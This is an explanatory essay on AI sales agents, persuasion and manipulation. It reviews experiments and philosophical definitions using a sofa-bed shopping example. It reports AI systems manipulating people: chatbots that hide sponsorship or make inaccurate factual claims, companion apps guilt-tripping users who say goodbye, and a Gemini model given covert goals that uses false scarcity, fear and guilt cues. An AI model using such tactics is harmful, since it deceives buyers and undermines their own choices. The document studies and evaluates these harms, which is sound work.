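The researchers tested eight instructions, and telling the model to argue with facts worked best. Two techniques from political campaigning, recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values and drawing on personal experience, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The researchers randomised the instructions but not the number of claims, so this association may not be causal. A model that argues with facts may also sound more expert, which could explain part of the effect.

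The same methods made the models less accurate. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

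When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but persuaded no better, so falsehood itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people. A likelier explanation is that a model runs out of solid facts when it has to make so many claims, and listeners can't tell which claims are weak. Petty and Cacioppo also found that the number of arguments swayed their less attentive students.

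There is some evidence that facts persuade consumers too. In *LLMs as Scalable Tools for Interactive Consumer Behavior Experiments*, language models tried to change people's views on iPhones and Android phones, Amazon and Walmart, and eating meat. Factual appeals were particularly effective at changing both attitudes and choices. Appeals to majority opinion and other openly manipulative tactics were less effective.

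The loss of accuracy may be smaller for products, because buyers can check some claims. The sofa-bed shopper can compare the agent's price and measurements with the product page, and will find out if the sofa bed doesn't fit through the door. But they can't check in advance how the mattress will feel after three years. A shop that wants to avoid returns has good reason to keep its agent accurate about measurements, but less reason to worry about vague claims of comfort and durability. The models that promoted books for Salvi and colleagues likewise relied more on praise that buyers couldn't check than on false claims.

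Buyers also have to make the effort to check the advice they get. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, many investors chose the worse fund on the chatbot's advice, although they could have compared the fees. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered investors, but significantly less.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people earned money for correctly answering quiz questions with two possible answers. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding, argued for an answer that was sometimes wrong. People gave the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a human did. Some would have answered incorrectly without any persuasion. The rules also forbade looking anything up, so the experiment resembles a phone call more than online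 shopping. The researchers suspect that Claude did better because it expressed more conviction.

Claude's influence declined over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' did not. Customers who use the same shopping assistant every week might likewise learn when to distrust it, but someone who buys a sofa bed once in ten years won't have the chance to.

### Advice tailored to the person

Early results suggested that personalisation makes AI messages much more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages tailored to people's psychological profiles, including messages about consumer products. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, the tailored messages were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones. However, participants read short texts rather than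 conversing with the AI.

The gain in the political experiments was much smaller, at 0.43 points. None of the several methods the researchers tried added more than 1 point, including those that gave the model a participant's opinion, the reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that findings conflict because experiments use personal information in different ways.

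The measured benefit of personalisation also depends on what personalised messages are compared with. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested charity appeals and found that personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of two studies, while falsely personalised messages did worse than generic ones in both. An experiment that compares well-matched messages only with badly matched ones will therefore exaggerate the benefit of tailoring. A shop that guesses wrongly about a customer may do worse than if it had used a generic message.

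*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written and human-written product adverts. Participants liked the two about equally when both were tailored to their personality, and preferred the AI's adverts 59.1% of the time when both used general appeals such as expert authority. The study didn't test tailored adverts against generic ones, so it can't show which sell more.

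The closest test to personalised sales advice is an investment experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026). The researchers asked 240 Americans with experience of the stock market to rank three unnamed pharmaceutical companies as investments, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI always argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it framed its arguments around their circumstances and values. For a separately chosen half, it matched its way of talking to their personality.

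Arguments that fitted people's circumstances had a large effect, with 59.2% of participants changing their ranking, compared with 35.0% without such arguments. Matching their communication style had a smaller apparent effect (53.3% against 40.8%), which was not reliable once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes tested.

Personal circumstances may matter more to an investment than to a political opinion. Someone about to retire has good reason to prefer a steady company, and an adviser who points this out is being helpful. But this AI argued for its assigned ranking whoever the investor was, and tailored only its arguments to them. A sales agent could likewise tell a family that the 850-dollar sofa bed is sturdy enough for children, and tell a single person that it is stylish enough for guests.

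Participants didn't invest any money, and their stated intentions give reason for caution about what they would have done. Their ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company moved towards the AI's ranking by about 27 points whether or not the AI had tailored its arguments. Personalisation changed the order in which people ranked the companies but had no detectable effect on their stated intention to invest. This can happen when two options are nearly equal, because a small change of preference is enough to swap them.

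People who received tailored arguments said the AI had influenced them more (5.20 against 4.46 on a seven-point scale), but their ratings of its trustworthiness, intelligence and correctness weren't reliably higher or lower. A shop that relied on customer ratings of those qualities to detect undue influence would probably have missed it.

### Company, personality and emotion

Salespeople also persuade through their manner, their sense of the customer's mood and other people's reactions. Researchers have tested AI versions of all three, but not on purchases.

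In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people in Japan chatted with an AI that encouraged them to eat regular or balanced meals. In three of the four groups, a second AI called Yuu joined the chat as a fellow listener and expressed doubts. Yuu then either became convinced in the third turn or stayed unconvinced. When Yuu had first made small talk with participants and later became convinced, participants' attitudes improved by 0.63 points more on a five-point scale than when Yuu stayed unconvinced.

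That comparison makes the tactic look stronger than it is. Participants with no second listener improved by 0.36 points more than those with an unconvinced Yuu, so a convinced and friendly Yuu added only about 0.27 points over having no second listener, a difference that could be chance. Without the small talk, participants with a convinced Yuu did slightly worse than those with no Yuu, which could also be chance. The experiment is better evidence that an unconvinced listener makes persuasion less effective than that a convinced one makes it more effective. If this applies to shopping, a seller would gain little from adding an artificial fellow customer, but a buyer might benefit from bringing a sceptical friend.

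An agent's personality has had little effect on donations. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in Europe talk for three minutes to one of eight chatbots about a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbots were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of a virtual 10 euros to give, and the amounts did not differ reliably between chatbots. People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less but gave slightly more after talking to them, a borderline result that needs repeating. The test of authority was weak, because only 59% of people in a separate check could tell whether a chatbot was meant to be authoritative or submissive. Still, Rahman and colleagues also found no reliable effect of style on decisions, so an agent's manner may matter less than its arguments.

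An agent could also adapt to signals that customers don't know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets defended their opinions against a chatbot. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size and was told to infer their state and adapt its tone. Over the 93 conversations that the researchers could score for direction, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale when it had the data.

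Participants learned about the sensing halfway through. There was no reliable evidence that this changed the sensing's effect on their opinions, but a study of 24 people could easily miss such a change. The sensing's effect on how persuasive they rated the chatbot did shrink, from 1.42 points to 0.33. Because everyone learned about the sensing at the same stage, tiredness or practice could also have contributed to that drop. People may have been responding to a more assertive chatbot rather than to its use of their data, since 68% of its replies contained a question mark with sensing on, compared with 92% with it off.

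Open emotional appeals are already common in companion apps, which offer AI characters as friends or partners. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play users who chatted briefly with six apps and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, designed for wellbeing, used no such tactics.

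They then tested these tactics on 1,161 adults. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after that message, and anger helped explain the extra messages people sent after all the tactics, but guilt and enjoyment did not. In a sample of people who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

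A shop's agent could easily copy the curiosity tactic by mentioning one more offer as the customer says goodbye. But the experiment measured staying rather than buying, and a customer who stays to complain is hardly closer to buying. In another experiment by the same researchers, the tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

### Which buyers are most susceptible?

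People vary widely in how easily an AI persuades them. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, some participants followed Claude on one question in ten and others on all of them. Researchers know much less about how to predict these differences.

Less experienced buyers may be easier to persuade. In Rahman and colleagues' study of investors, 52.0% of self-described beginners and intermediates changed their ranking, compared with 38.6% of advanced investors and experts. After correction for multiple tests, that difference could be due to chance. The less experienced investors did reliably report being influenced more, and their confidence in their ranking rose twice as much. Most of them described themselves as intermediate, so the study is weak evidence about complete novices. In Fang and colleagues' study, less experienced shoppers also responded more to AI tools, though not necessarily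 because they were easier to influence.

Trust in AI increased persuasion in the experiments on phones, shops and meat. Investors who initially disagreed most with the AI's ranking moved furthest towards it, even though they judged its advice less correct. Having the most room to move could partly explain their larger shifts, but they were also more likely to change their ranking at all.

The experiments described here mostly recruited adults through paid online research platforms, so they can't show how an AI sales agent affects children, people with dementia or people in debt who are looking for a loan. A persuasive agent could harm these buyers most.

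### What a chat reveals about a buyer

Conversation makes an AI more persuasive, at least in politics. In the British experiments, reading a 200-word message from an AI moved opinions by 6 to 7 points, and talking to the same model added another 3 to 4. One likely reason is that a chatbot can respond to the objections a person has, while a written message can address only those anticipated in advance.

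A web page can record what a shopper clicks on and how long they look at it. In a chat, the shopper may also explain why they want a sofa bed, who will sleep on it, how much they can spend and what worries them. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* quotes Jacob Teeny, one of Matz's co-authors, who compares this kind of tailoring to an individual seller with all the information possible. A good seller needs much of that information to recommend the right product, but it also reveals which argument is most likely to work on the customer.

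De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye before leaving in 12% to 23% of conversations with three chatbots, and more often in longer conversations. A goodbye gives a sales agent the chance to make one last appeal before the customer closes the page.

*Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) points out that a recommendation in a transcript doesn't show whether anyone bought the product. A shop can find out by matching chats to orders, but the company behind a general chatbot often can't see what its users buy elsewhere.

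Access to other records could change that. Rahman and colleagues note that in June 2026 ChatGPT introduced a feature that lets users connect their financial accounts and save details about their finances for later conversations. Those records might show the assistant, before the sofa-bed shopper types anything, whether the shopper's 600 dollars is a firm limit or an opening bid.

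## Where does persuasion become manipulation?

A sales agent might learn that the sofa-bed shopper can't spend more than 600 dollars. It could then look for the best sofa bed at that price, or for tactics that get people to overspend. Either approach could raise sales, and the shopper might well thank the agent either way. Most people would call only the second approach manipulation, but philosophers disagree about why, and which common sales tactics count as manipulation depends on the definition.

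### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to make people's decisions worse or less their own. The researchers, most of them at Google, acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence that exercise improves health and shame a client about their body in the same session.

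Coercion uses force or the threat of it. In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein also applies the term to an employer's threat to fire anyone who won't work on Saturdays. Coercion is usually open, because a threat works only if the victim understands it. A shop's chat agent can rarely coerce customers, because they can close the chat.

Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, and it doesn't require a lie. Sunstein's examples include a seller who truthfully gives the price of an airline ticket as $199 but leaves out fees that bring the total to $299. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation.

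A nudge is a subtle, deliberate change in how someone presents a choice, meant to lead people to a better decision without forcing them. For example, patients seem more willing to have an operation if the surgeon says 90% survive than if the surgeon says 10% die. Defenders of nudges point out that some steering is unavoidable, because the surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other and a shop has to show one sofa bed first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse someone who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Likewise, a shop that always shows its most profitable sofa bed first can't justify this by saying something had to come first. It can't easily call this a nudge either, unless that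 sofa bed is also the better choice for the shopper.

### Influence that the buyer can't see

One influential view is that manipulation is hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) call influence hidden when people aren't aware of how someone is influencing them and couldn't easily become aware of it. Shoppers who know that the shop earns more on the 850-dollar model can discount the agent's praise for it or ask what is wrong with the cheaper one. Without knowing this, they may believe the decision is entirely their own when the shop's interests have shaped it. Manipulation can cost people money, but Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to people's autonomy, their ability to make their own choices.

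This view clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. But people also seem to manipulate each other openly. In an example by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Mike doesn't want his daughter Janice to go on holiday to New York, so he spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, even though she can see what he is doing.

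In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) offer a possible reply. They argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Neither description fits Janice well, because Mike has given her no new evidence that New York is dangerous and she remains free to go.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, raises another problem for the view that an influence must stay hidden to be manipulation. Suppose a car salesperson tells a buyer to imagine what their colleagues will think of the car, and the buyer sees through this appeal to pride. On this view, the salesperson hasn't manipulated the buyer, but would have manipulated a less alert buyer with the same words. Similarly, in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the 22% of readers who reported bias in the persuasive chatbot would have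 escaped manipulation by noticing the bias. Klenk worries that governments would then prefer to teach the public to be more alert, which is easier than making sellers behave better.

Defenders could avoid this problem by counting any attempt to hide an influence as manipulation, whether or not it succeeds. Klenk notes that Susser and colleagues reject this change, though they could still criticise a failed attempt as attempted manipulation. The change also wouldn't help with Mike, who isn't trying to hide anything.

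### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argues that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of certain ideals: beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and people should pay most attention to what matters most for their choice. Philosophers often describe this as trickery, but it doesn't require lying. An agent can distort a shopper's attention by talking about the 580-dollar model's mattress, which really is thin, until the shopper forgets that guests come only a few nights a year.

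This account could also explain the guilt trip, if Janice's guilt is excessive. But in Noggle's original version, influencers are manipulative only if they are trying to cause a state of mind that they themselves consider faulty. In Barnhill's example, Mike believes that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty, so by this standard he isn't manipulating her. The same would be true of a salesperson who sincerely thinks every home needs a storage drawer. Other philosophers use an objective standard, under which Mike's sincerity makes no difference. That standard would also be easier to apply to a chatbot, which may not have any opinion about how guilty a customer should feel.

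Nagging is a harder case for either standard. A teenager who asks for a new phone every day until a parent gives in hasn't tricked anyone. In a 2025 book, Noggle replies that such pressure works when people act against their own better judgement, which is a mistake of choice rather than belief. A shopper who has settled on the 580-dollar model but takes the other one after the agent's fifth "are you sure?" makes this mistake. But the parent may reasonably decide that ending the nagging is worth the price of a phone, which isn't a mistake, and the nagging still seems manipulative.

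### Choices without reflection

In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein defines manipulation as trickery that doesn't treat people as capable of "reflective and deliberative choice", and thinks this lack of respect makes it wrong. As an example, Sunstein jokes that people who dislike the book will make its author, who has two children and two dogs at home, sad and barely able to cope. The tactic is as open as Mike's, and it gives people no information about whether the book is good.

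*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons for respecting people's own choices. The first, from Immanuel Kant's philosophy, is that manipulation insults people's dignity by taking away their control over their actions. The second, a practical one, is that people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do. The sofa-bed shopper knows who visits, how often, and what else the money could buy. An agent that bypasses the shopper's judgement loses the benefit of that knowledge, even if it is meant to help.

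Influence is often acceptable even when it involves little deliberation. People dress up for job interviews, and governments put frightening pictures on cigarette packets. Emotions can also be good reasons. A shopper who pays more for a thicker mattress after imagining an elderly parent waking up in pain isn't being irrational. If every appeal to feeling were manipulation, sellers could do little more than list product specifications.

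One could reply that an emotional appeal is fair if the feeling fits the facts. The image of the parent in pain is fair if the parent is coming to stay and the cheaper mattress really is bad for their back, but not if all the guests are healthy students. This seems like common sense to me, but it relies on Noggle's idea that emotions should suit the situation, so deliberation alone no longer separates persuasion from manipulation.

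In the book, Sunstein doubts that a single definition of manipulation can cover every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sunstein wants only an approximate definition, good enough to establish a legal right against the worst forms. Sunstein also denies that manipulation is wrong by definition, since a doctor might manipulate a patient to protect them from a serious health risk.

### A seller who doesn't care about reasons

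Klenk instead proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons they may have for doing so. By this test, influence is manipulative if the influencer would have used the same method even if it revealed no such reasons.

Suppose a shop tries ten closing messages and keeps whichever sells the most sofa beds. The winning message accurately states the bed's folded width, which helps shoppers with narrow staircases. But the shop would have used a line about making the neighbours jealous if that had sold more. On Klenk's account, the shop is acting manipulatively even though its message is true and useful. Mike is also acting manipulatively if he would have used guilt whether or not it showed Janice a reason to stay at home.

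One objection is that this definition would make much ordinary selling manipulation. Klenk accepts this but denies that manipulation is always wrong, pointing out that parents often influence small children without trying to make them understand the reasons. The reply is consistent, but it means that a shop can't tell from the definition alone whether it has wronged a customer. The definition is more useful for examining how a seller chooses its messages, which matters when software makes that choice thousands of times a day.

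### Buyers who end up better off

Barnhill's 2014 definition of manipulation keeps Noggle's ideals and adds a condition about the target's interests. Manipulators make people fall short of the ideals for beliefs, desires or emotions in ways that usually go against those people's interests, or probably do in that situation. This explains why few people object to a friend who exaggerates a little to cheer them up.

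However, manipulation can benefit its target. Suppose an agent falsely says that only two of the $850 sofa beds are left, and the shopper buys one in a hurry. A month later, a parent with a bad back comes to stay and sleeps well on it. The shopper is glad to have the better mattress but could still reasonably resent the lie.

Barnhill can point to the word "typically", because false claims about stock usually work against buyers even if this one didn't. But whether a lie typically works against buyers depends on which other lies it is grouped with. False scarcity claims in general probably harm buyers, while those from an agent that lies only when its recommendation is right for the customer might not. It would be strange if being selective in this way meant that the agent wasn't manipulating its customers.

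El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the problem by separating harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Manipulation always does some harm in the process because it fails to respect people's autonomy, though a good enough purpose may outweigh that harm. Even rational persuasion can have a harmful outcome. Their example is someone who has good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but doesn't know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. An honest sales agent could recommend a sofa bed that turns out not to fit up the stairs.

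In the book experiment, steered readers valued their books about as much, on average, as other readers did, so the experiment found little harm in the outcome. But the chatbot concealed the sponsorship and described the books unequally, which harms the process of choosing even if people enjoy the books.

### Does creating a desire wrong the buyer?

In 1958, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared consumers influenced by advertising to someone whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. If sellers create the desires that their products satisfy, it isn't obvious that buying the products leaves anyone better off.

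The philosopher Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very rarely manipulates people or undermines their autonomy. People get most of their desires from the culture around them, including desires for music and good food, so a desire can be their own even if it came from outside. It matters more whether they are content to have it when they think about it. Roger Crisp replied in 1987 that persuasive advertising can work without people's knowledge, so they never get to decide whether to accept the desire it creates. They might well reject it if they found out how the advertiser had produced it.

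Both arguments suggest a test, which is whether the buyer would still have a desire after learning where it came from. The sofa-bed shopper may never have thought about a storage drawer until the agent mentioned one. If they learn that the agent mentioned it because the shop earns more on that model, they may still want somewhere to keep the bedding. But if they want the sofa bed because the agent said that people of taste choose it, that desire would probably fade once they learned that the agent says this to everyone. So creating a desire doesn't in itself wrong the buyer, but the way a seller creates it can. The test isn't perfect, because people are good at finding reasons to keep wanting what they already want.

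A 1997 review by Michael Phillips, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate its influence. The evidence he reviewed predates advertising based on detailed personal data. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (Zard, 2024) describes how the American retailer Target used purchases to predict which customers were pregnant, then sent those customers booklets about nappies. An AI sales agent can go further by asking questions and changing its argument when the customer objects. Phillips's conclusion may still be right about television commercials, but it is not much reassurance about a chatbot that got 61% of readers to choose a sponsored book.

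### Five ways to sell the sofa bed

The accounts are easier to compare when applied to the same sale. In each version below, the agent recommends the 850-dollar model to the shopper with 600 dollars.

- **Honest advice.** The agent says that the shop earns more on this model, that its mattress is better for long stays, and that the 580-dollar one is fine for a few nights a year.
- **One-sided warnings.** The agent accurately praises the 850-dollar model and mentions drawbacks only for the others. All its statements are true.
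- **Invented scarcity.** The agent says that only two are left, although the warehouse is full.
- **Labelled flattery.** The agent marks the model "Sponsored" and adds that someone with the shopper's eye for design will appreciate it.
- **Timing.** The shopper mentions a recent separation and says that they can't face another decision. The agent picks this moment to offer a genuine discount that it could have offered at any time.

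The philosophers haven't judged these cases, so the verdicts are inferences from their definitions. The last column applies Barnhill's definition, which combines faulty states of mind with the buyer's interests.

| Version | Hidden influence | Faulty state of mind | Disrespect for deliberation | Careless influence | Against the buyer's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | No | No | No | No, if the shop means to inform | No |
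| One-sided warnings | Yes, if unnoticed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Invented scarcity | Yes, if believed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled flattery | Probably not | Yes, if the praise is empty | Probably | Yes | Depends on the usual result |
| Timing | Yes | Depends on the effect of the distress | Yes | Yes | Depends on the usual result |

Invented scarcity is the easiest case to call manipulation, because it pressures the shopper with a lie. Most of these accounts condemn one-sided warnings almost as strongly, although every statement in them is true. A rule that banned only false statements would therefore miss one-sided warnings, which were closely linked to readers' choices in the book experiment.

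The accounts disagree about flattery because the shopper can see both the label and the compliment. If manipulation has to be hidden, there isn't much to object to. For Klenk, openness makes no difference, since a compliment about the shopper's taste gives no information about the sofa bed and the agent would have offered it anyway. Someone who thinks manipulation has to be hidden could answer that people may see a label without realising how it bears on the agent's arguments, as Salvi and colleagues suspect happened with their readers. But by that standard almost any influence is partly hidden, because few people know exactly why a compliment works on them.

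In the timing case, whether the offer is manipulative depends on why the agent makes it at that moment. Suppose the shopper is upset because a parent arrives on Friday and has nowhere to sleep. An immediate offer of fast delivery addresses the cause of the distress. But an agent that makes the offer because tired and unhappy people are less likely to compare prices is exploiting the distress. The shopper might see the same message in both cases, so a transcript of one conversation may not be enough to tell them apart.

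Some philosophers conclude from such disagreements that manipulation has no single definition. Shlomo Cohen, for instance, thinks cases only resemble each other to varying degrees. Barnhill suggested in 2022 that for practical purposes it is often more useful to identify what people object to in an influence, and ask whether that is a problem, than to agree on a definition. A shop can follow this advice by requiring its agent to apply the same standards to every product's drawbacks.

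### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Most of these accounts were written about human manipulators, who want something and know roughly what they are doing. An AI sales agent may produce the same messages without wanting anything. One response is that manipulation doesn't require intent, and another is that it does, so software can't manipulate. Philosophers have also suggested that machines manipulate only in a looser sense of the word.

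Even a person may need little intent to count as a manipulator. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. Klenk's definition requires little more, but in 2021 Klenk doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons to people, because most machines couldn't understand causes. That argument is weaker now that language models can explain why a mattress suits a bad back. But a model that can give reasons may still not choose its messages because they reveal those reasons.

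Carroll and colleagues break the question into four dimensions, which researchers can examine without deciding whether a machine has a mind.

| Dimension | What it asks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does influencing people increase the system's reward in training? | A system may not act on an incentive, or may manipulate without one by imitating human texts |
| Intent | Does the system act as if it were reasoning or planning how its behaviour serves a goal? | Researchers have no agreed way to measure this |
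| Covertness | How unaware are people of the way the system is trying to change them? | Asking people about it may prompt them to say that they noticed something |
| Harm | Are people worse off than they would have been without the influence? | Someone has to decide what would have happened otherwise and which changes are bad |

Researchers can look for an incentive to influence people by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and checking for a path from the system's actions to its reward that passes through a person's state of mind. If a sales agent is rewarded for orders, one such path runs from its message to the shopper's belief about stock levels, then to the order and the reward. The path exists whether the belief is true or false, so an incentive to influence people isn't necessarily an incentive to deceive them.

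Intent helps separate a pattern from an accident. An agent might say "only two left" once because it misread the catalogue. If it says so mainly to hesitant shoppers, and switches to another pressure tactic when they say they're in no hurry, its behaviour looks more like a plan. Carroll and colleagues use "intent" in this sense, without claiming that the system is conscious or has moral status.

Carroll and colleagues consider covertness a likely requirement for manipulation, so open guilt trips pose the same problem for them as for Susser and colleagues. Harm is hard to judge because it depends on the alternative. The shopper may be better off with the 850-dollar model than with nothing, but worse off than with the 580-dollar one. The four dimensions therefore don't define manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues don't offer a definition. But the dimensions let people say what is wrong with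 a particular agent even when they disagree about whether to call it manipulative.

Alternatively, we can ask about the company that deploys the agent. A shop that tells its agent to get as many orders as possible, and never checks how the agent gets them, has an aim and is reckless about the means. That fits Baron's description of a manipulator even if the software has no intentions. Carroll and colleagues likewise insist that describing a system's intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

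This approach has the advantage of blaming someone who can change the agent, but several companies may be involved. One may have trained the model, another turned it into a sales agent, and a third written the prompt, while a sponsor paid for the recommendation. It would be reasonable to hold each responsible for what it controlled and could have checked. For example, the shop can check the agent's claims about stock against its own inventory, but only the vendor may know which sales conversations the model learned from.

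A shop that has tested its sales agent for false claims may still find one, such as "only two left", in a transcript. If it corrects the fault at once, it is hard to accuse the shop of manipulation. It should still tell the shopper that the claim was false and offer to take the sofa bed back.

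## How can manipulation be measured separately from sales success?

Suppose two agents each sell 100 of the 850-dollar sofa beds in a month. One asks who will sleep on the bed and recommends this model only to people whose guests stay for weeks. The other falsely tells every customer that only two are left. Their sales figures are identical. The figures also leave out customers who heard the false claim and bought nothing, even though the agent tried to manipulate them too.

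To tell these agents apart, researchers have to examine what each agent said and what happened to its buyers. Those who examine the agent's words usually count manipulative cues, which are recognisable tactics such as false urgency or guilt. A model's propensity is how often it uses these cues. Its efficacy is how often people change their beliefs or actions after talking to it.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

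*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro. Each participant gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. About a third then read six information cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with the model for at least five exchanges.

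In every chat the model had a covert goal, such as promoting the risky fund. The researchers told one version to pursue its goal with specific manipulative cues. They gave the other version the goal but no cues, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The second set of instructions resembles what a fairly careful shop might give its sales agent.

The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, casting doubt on other sources, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. In the policy chats, at least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. If cues occurred at random across replies, over a third of five-reply conversations with the goal-only model would contain at least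 one. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real share may be smaller.

Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, in some cases by giving up part of a bonus payment. The percentages below come from the study's counts. "Strengthened" means people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted option moved at least half the remaining distance to full support. "Switched" means people who leaned the other way changed sides.

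| Task | Outcome | Information cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy | Switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy | Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy | Donated from their bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment | Strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Investment | Switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment | Asked for a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
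| Investment | Invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Supplements | Strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Supplements | Switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Supplements | Asked for a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Supplements | Paid for a trial from their bonus | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On three of the twelve outcomes, the model told to manipulate did reliably better than the model given only a goal. In the policy task, it did not do reliably better on any outcome, even though its rate of manipulative cues was more than three times as high. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates doesn't consistently predict how well the manipulation works, so evaluators have to measure the two separately.

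That conclusion rests mainly on the policy task, the only one in which the researchers scored cues. The instruction to manipulate made the biggest difference with supplements, where 55% switched, compared with 41% without it. The researchers didn't score cues in those conversations, so cues may matter more for products than the policy results suggest.

In the policy chats, people were less likely to change their beliefs or act when the model appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on other sources. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. As in the book experiment, the model's tactics may also have depended on the person. For example, it may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

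The chats had their largest effects relative to the cards in the investment task, partly because the investment cards were weak. Only 17% of people strengthened their choice after reading these cards, compared with 58% after reading the supplement cards, which presented invented user reviews. In the chats with the model told to manipulate, more people strengthened their preference for a supplement than for a fund. The bonus results are also ambiguous, because participants could invest in any mix of funds they chose. The chat may have made some people more confident about investing without persuading them to favor the promoted fund.

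Indian participants also differed reliably from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and supplement tasks, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to act, so a seller can't assume that results from American customers will hold in India.

For a shop, the main gap in the design is that no group talked to an honest adviser. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures how much more a chat persuades than a biased text. Changing someone's mind also doesn't necessarily harm them, since a nervous investor may be better off in the safe fund. The researchers use changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in for harm, partly because causing participants real losses would be unethical.

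### How reliable is a count of cues?

Reading every reply by hand would take too long, so Akbulut and colleagues used another language model as a judge, giving it definitions and a few examples. The judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by outside experts, but it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier judge had flagged.

Experts and laypeople also disagreed. On a small sample of hard cases, agreement was 0.15 between experts and the judge and −0.046 between experts and laypeople, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge captures something more stable than lay opinion does, but 0.15 is still poor agreement.

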